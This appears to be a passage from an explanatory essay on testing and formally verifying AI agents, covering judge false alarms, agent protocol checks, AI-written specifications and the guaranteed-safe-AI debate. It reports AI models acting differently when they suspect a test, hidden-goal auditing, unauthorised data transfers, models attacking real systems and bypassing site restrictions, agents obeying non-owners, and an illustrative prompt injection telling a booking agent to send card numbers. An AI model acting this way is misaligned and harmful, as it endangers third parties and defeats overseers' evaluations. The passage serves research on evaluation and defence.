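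Other investigators use several tools and look for problems nobody has described to them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools examined a model trained to have a hidden goal. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

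### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these methods need a way to decide whether a run broke the rule. Suppose the booking agent misleads a customer about refunds once in 10,000 runs. Suppose also that a model judge catches every such case but flags 1% of honest conversations. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 101 alarms, about 100 of them false.

In general, if p is the failure probability, s the share of failures the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

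ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the estimated failure rate far more than its missed failures do. If the true rate is 0.01%, missing 20% of failures makes the estimate 20% too low, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other runs makes it about 100 times too high. Subtracting the false alarms afterwards works only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate f very precisely, because an error of just 0.01 percentage points in f is as large as the true failure rate.

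Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would raise an alarm, which in this example is still 1.01%. Angell and colleagues name their judge as a possible source of error. They found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. False alarms could explain much of that increase, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. However, their judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so it cannot have made errors that often on every model's answers.

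An unreliable judge is still useful as a filter. A person who reads 101 flagged conversations instead of 10,000 does about a hundredth of the work to find the real failure. A second judge with the same 1% error rate would cut the 100 false alarms to one if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Two language models may well misread the same ambiguous sentence, so the actual improvement is likely to be smaller.

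Some behaviours are much rarer than one in 10,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. At that rate, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions would raise at least 5,000 false alarms for each real case.

### Simulated tools and real websites

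A simulated airline site may differ from the real one. If its fares never change during payment, the £195 trace cannot occur. If it accepts payments that the real site would block, the search will find failures that customers would never see.

Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Upstox describes an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected so. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems. The company withheld the full results of one set of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison, it explains that the model often said it was being tested in all three scenarios, and that its behaviour there might not represent what it would do in a real emergency. If an agent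 misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, more runs of a recognisable test will not reveal the misbehaviour, just as more simulated trips without snow do not help the self-driving car.

Models have also made the opposite mistake of treating real systems as simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These actions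 show what the models do when they believe the targets are simulated, so they are poor evidence of how the models would treat targets they knew were real. False alarms also matter in a review of this size, because a filter that wrongly flagged 0.01% of 481 million transcripts would leave about 48,000 for people to read.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, submitting forms and working around site restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic then suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests, but the tests now have to use copies or simulations of websites, which may leave out the restrictions that Claude worked around.

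Testers can also give agents real tools in a contained setting. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up a live laboratory where agents had email accounts, file systems, a chat service and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some trying to cause trouble. The study documents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. Because the researchers chose what to try as they went, the cases show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

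## Who writes the model: agent protocols and AI-written specifications

Agents exchange messages through protocols that have written rules, even though nobody can write exact rules for what a language model will say. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, specifies how an agent asks a program to run a tool and how the program returns the result. Its software kits get more than 97 million downloads a month. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent hands a task to another. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) turned the rules of these and three other agent protocols into formal models, used a model checker to search for violations, and began replaying the violating traces on real software.

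### From a written rule to a live test

The protocols' rules are written in ordinary prose, so the researchers start by collecting every clause that affects behaviour. For MCP, they collected 37 clauses from eight documents. They record who each clause applies to and how binding it is (MUST, SHOULD, MAY, or not specified). They then compile these records into the modelling language TLA+, and its model checker, TLC, returns a shortest trace for each rule it finds broken.

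The models separate three kinds of action: steps that the protocol allows, ordinary events such as a credential expiring, and an attacker's moves. This lets a reader see from a trace whether the failure needs an attacker.

The researchers check 11 principles. One of them, prompt integrity, is that text from outside, such as a tool's output, must not change the instructions an agent works under. Suppose the flight-booking agent looks up a fare, and an attacker has hidden a sentence in the airline's page telling the agent to send the customer's card number to a certain address. The violation takes three steps:

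1. The agent asks a server to run the fare search.
2. The server returns the page's text, including the attacker's sentence.
3. The text reaches the language model unaltered, alongside its real instructions.

To replay a trace, an adapter translates each step into a real request, such as a tool call, and checks whether the software broke the same rule. The live tests for MCP inject text like the attacker's sentence and also inspect the source code for missing safeguards. Under MCP's specification, servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs", but Zheng and Zhang report that the reference software kit did no sanitising.

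In other cases the protocol itself is the weak point. Another of the 11 principles is that a credential must stop working when its session ends:

G (session closed → credential revoked)

Credential expiry is only a SHOULD for servers in MCP, so software that leaves a credential valid after the session closes breaks the principle without breaking a binding rule. A2A does not specify whether an agent may pass on more authority than it received.

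TLC found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. The researchers then ran 42 tests on live software. They say these tests confirmed violations but do not say how many, because they are still disclosing some findings privately to developers. The researchers chose the principles themselves, so the 33 violations are not a count of bugs. They classify nine examples by how binding the rule is, and only two of these concern a MUST.

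They also modelled what happens when a program called a bridge connects two protocols, or two servers that use the same one. Of 21 rules for these combinations, 20 failed, and none of the 20 failures would appear in a model of one protocol alone. For example, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go through another that never asks for it. But no protocol specifies what a bridge must do, so these results depend heavily on how the researchers modelled it. A real bridge that asked for consent itself would not have the fault in this example.

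### What the protocol model leaves out

The formal models include sessions, credentials, permissions and messages, but not the language model's choices. In the fare example, the trace ends when the attacker's sentence reaches the language model. Whether the language model obeys depends on its training, the wording and chance. Assuming that it obeys is reasonable when checking a protocol, but the trace then cannot show how often the attack would work.

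A protocol could pass all 11 checks and still carry messages from an agent that misleads customers about refunds, because a misleading sentence does not break any rule about messages. Finding that failure requires testing the language model itself.

The models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A failure that needs four agents would not appear in them, just as the circular disagreement among three aircraft could not have appeared in a model with two.

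People still had to interpret the documents, which they can misread. Zheng and Zhang therefore use separate categories for violations caused by their own modelling and for cases where the documents are ambiguous. Modelling part of Remote Agent's Executive took about 12 person-weeks in 1997, and AI agents can now do some of this work.

### Cheap proofs and narrow environments

AI has already greatly reduced the human work needed to produce proofs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem had an AI agent prove that programs built from open-source libraries never crash. The agent produced proofs for 239 programs covering 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it, because an independent proof checker rejects any invalid step. By comparison, verifying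 the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand took about 20 person-years.

A library runs only when another program calls it, so a proof also needs an environment model that describes the calling program. OSS-Verify used fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers had already written to feed random data to a library. A fuzz harness typically calls a few functions in one fixed order.

Lim and colleagues show the problem with a small example library that reads data from a stream in pieces. A program opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes, then asks for another 40 when only 24 are left. The library should cut the request to 24, but it compares the request with the total length instead of the remaining length, so it reads 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The fuzz harness never triggers this bug because it reads only once between opening and closing the stream. The proof that the harness never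 crashes is therefore correct even though the library has the bug.

In *Pre-QED*, AI agents write a wider environment model, called a verification harness, which is meant to cover every legal way of using the library. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The main agent reads the code and documentation and lists the rules that callers must follow. Some concern the order of calls, such as never reading from a closed stream. Others concern values, such as never asking for more data than the caller's buffer can hold.
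2. Another agent writes the ordering rules in temporal logic. For example, "¬read W open" means that no read happens before the first open. W is "weak until", which also allows for the possibility that no open ever happens.
3. A further agent writes a program that turns any string of input bytes into a series of calls and skips the calls that the rules forbid. A coverage check shows which functions and branches the program has not reached.
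4. A final step checks that the program and the formulas agree.

The resulting harness for the stream library can read twice from the same stream, so trying to prove that it never crashes would expose the bug.

The researchers produced harnesses for 29 libraries, with 234 ordering rules in total. On average, a harness included 89% of its library's functions, compared with 22% for the existing fuzz harnesses. These percentages measure only how many functions appear in a harness, not whether the harness tries them in every legal order and with every legal value. The researchers found new bugs when they tested the libraries with these harnesses, but they do not say how many. They have not proved the libraries free of crashes, which would require covering call sequences of any length, and they have released the harnesses as a challenge for others.

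This automation replaces a lot of manual writing. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors wrote 725 similar harnesses by hand in the first year of a project to verify Rust's standard library. In *Pre-QED*, people only review the harnesses. The researchers inspected every harness, compared its call sequences with the library's documentation, and did not have to rewrite any. But they left out two libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would have been too large for people to review properly.

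### Hidden failures and false alarms

An environment model can allow too little or too much. For the stream library, this one is too restrictive:

```
open a stream of 64 bytes
read 40 bytes from it
close it
check that every read stayed inside an open stream
```

A tool finds no violation here, because the bug needs a second read and the model never makes one. The next model is too permissive:

```
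choose any call: open, read or close
make the call, whether or not a stream is open
repeat any number of times
check that every read stayed inside an open stream
```

This model can find the real bug, but it can also produce a trace that opens a stream, closes it and then reads from it. The tool reports that trace as a violation, although the caller is at fault, because the library's rules forbid reading from a closed stream.

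The restrictive error is the more dangerous of the two because a missing behaviour leads to a clean result that looks exactly like a sound proof. A false alarm takes time to examine, but it comes with a trace that lets someone recognise it and reject it.

The example harness in *Pre-QED*, which its comments describe as covering legal clients of the library, contains errors of this kind:

- It never has more than one stream open, although Lim and colleagues say elsewhere that callers may have several open at once.
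- It never asks for a full buffer of 64 bytes, because its formula for the length gives only values from 0 to 63.
- It never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes, because a single byte sets the length.

A proof about this harness would not rule out bugs that need one of these conditions. The last limit could matter, since OSS-Verify found some bugs that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

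A specification of acceptable behaviour has the reverse effects, hiding failures if it accepts too much and causing false alarms if it accepts too little. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list and return −1 if the number is missing. The rule for inputs is a small environment model, and the rule for outputs defines which answers are correct.

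| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule too restrictive | It forbids lists with repeated numbers | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| Input rule too permissive | It allows unsorted lists | A correct program can fail |
| Output rule too restrictive | It does not accept −1 | A correct program fails |
| Output rule too permissive | It accepts any position of the number, not only the first | A wrong program can pass |

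### How often models write correct specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* measures how often AI agents avoid these errors. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Each agent reads a problem in ordinary language and writes one rule for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. The agent can test its work on three sample cases and spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on each task.

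The evaluator then runs the rules on many hidden cases, including some that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. A specification counts as correct only if it accepts every valid case and rejects every invalid one.

| Model | Correct specifications |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Many of the open models' failures were also syntax errors in the specification language, which are little evidence of whether the models understood the problem. But a specification can pass every hidden case and still be wrong about an untested case, so the true success rates of these models may be lower than those in the table.

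Writing the specification was sometimes harder for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, and it had solved 153 of them correctly in Python.

GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid case in 77% of tasks, but they also rejected every invalid case in only 58%. Many of its specifications were therefore too permissive, and a developer who tested them only with valid cases would not notice.

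Language models catch only some of the errors when they review specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 (26%) of 191 faulty specifications that it had written itself. The *Pre-QED* agents also relied partly on a language-model judge to check their temporal formulas, which is one reason the human review matters.

Reference specifications can be wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs. They found arguable errors in the reference specifications of 80 of its 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

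Agents do better when the code already exists and they only have to describe what it does. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a contract for each function in a C program, stating what the function requires and what it guarantees. On 50 programs from real projects, 97% of what the system wrote was correct (precision), and it wrote 89% of what it should have (recall). With these contracts, a verifier proved 604 of 811 target properties, compared with 523 for the best earlier method.

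A verifier can check these contracts against the code, but it cannot tell whether the code does what its users want. If a function rounds a price the wrong way, a contract that describes the wrong rounding will pass. Ma and colleagues also warn that a contract can pass because it specifies almost nothing. SpecAgent therefore includes a separate agent that looks for contracts that are too weak.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, presents an agent that infers general properties that Python code should satisfy and then looks for inputs that break them. Manual review found that 56% of its bug reports were valid, so people still had to sort the real bugs from many false alarms.

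### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to the effects of AI on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply strong evidence of safety. They want this evidence to rest on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
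- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. Under this proposal, the world model should also, where feasible, allow more than can really happen, so that its errors cause false alarms instead of hiding failures. But if it allows too much, no useful system could meet the guarantee.

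Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot give enough assurance when the stakes are high. Conditions may change after testing, a system may recognise the tests, and attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. ChatGPT, they point out, went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof depends on assumptions too, because it applies to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The check did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, according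 to one analysis that Dickson cites.

The gap is much wider for the dangers that worry safety researchers most. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require a model of how it affects the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and scientists would also have to measure their starting condition. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling the biology needed "wildly past the state of the art".

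A commenter on Dickson's article calls this a straw man, because the actual proposals are narrower. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof about a fixed list of sequences would not require a simulated human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the proof would not cover dangerous new sequences. Dickson also asks how buyers would know that their machine matches the one in the proof. Checking its circuits for defects and hidden changes might mean taking it apart.

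Supporters also argue that engineers can design new systems to make proofs easier, so they do not have to verify every possible system. Engineers can build on the well-tested mathematical models they already have of materials, fluids and circuits. This argument is most convincing for equipment that people design and control, such as computer hardware, and less convincing for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

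The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably make proofs easier, but saw little evidence that it would solve the harder problems of modelling and specification. The 600,000-line proofs bear out his prediction about proofs. *Pre-QED* and SpecAgent show that AI can now do much of the modelling as well, at least for software. But software follows exact rules that an agent can read, so these results do not show that AI can model a human body or a society.

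*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026), an essay, argues for using formal methods to check the work of powerful AI systems, but says that specification is very difficult even for experts and that nobody has come close to solving the problem. A commenter on the essay adds that better tools would only move the difficulty elsewhere. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from a specification, but it cannot check from the specification alone whether that specification fits the world.

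Researchers, companies and government institutes discussed the same question in Singapore in May 2026, at a meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that current formal methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, although further research may produce practical techniques. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, were on its steering committee. The report lists several uses of formal verification, including proofs about the code that AI systems write, the software that surrounds a model, and the measures that contain it.
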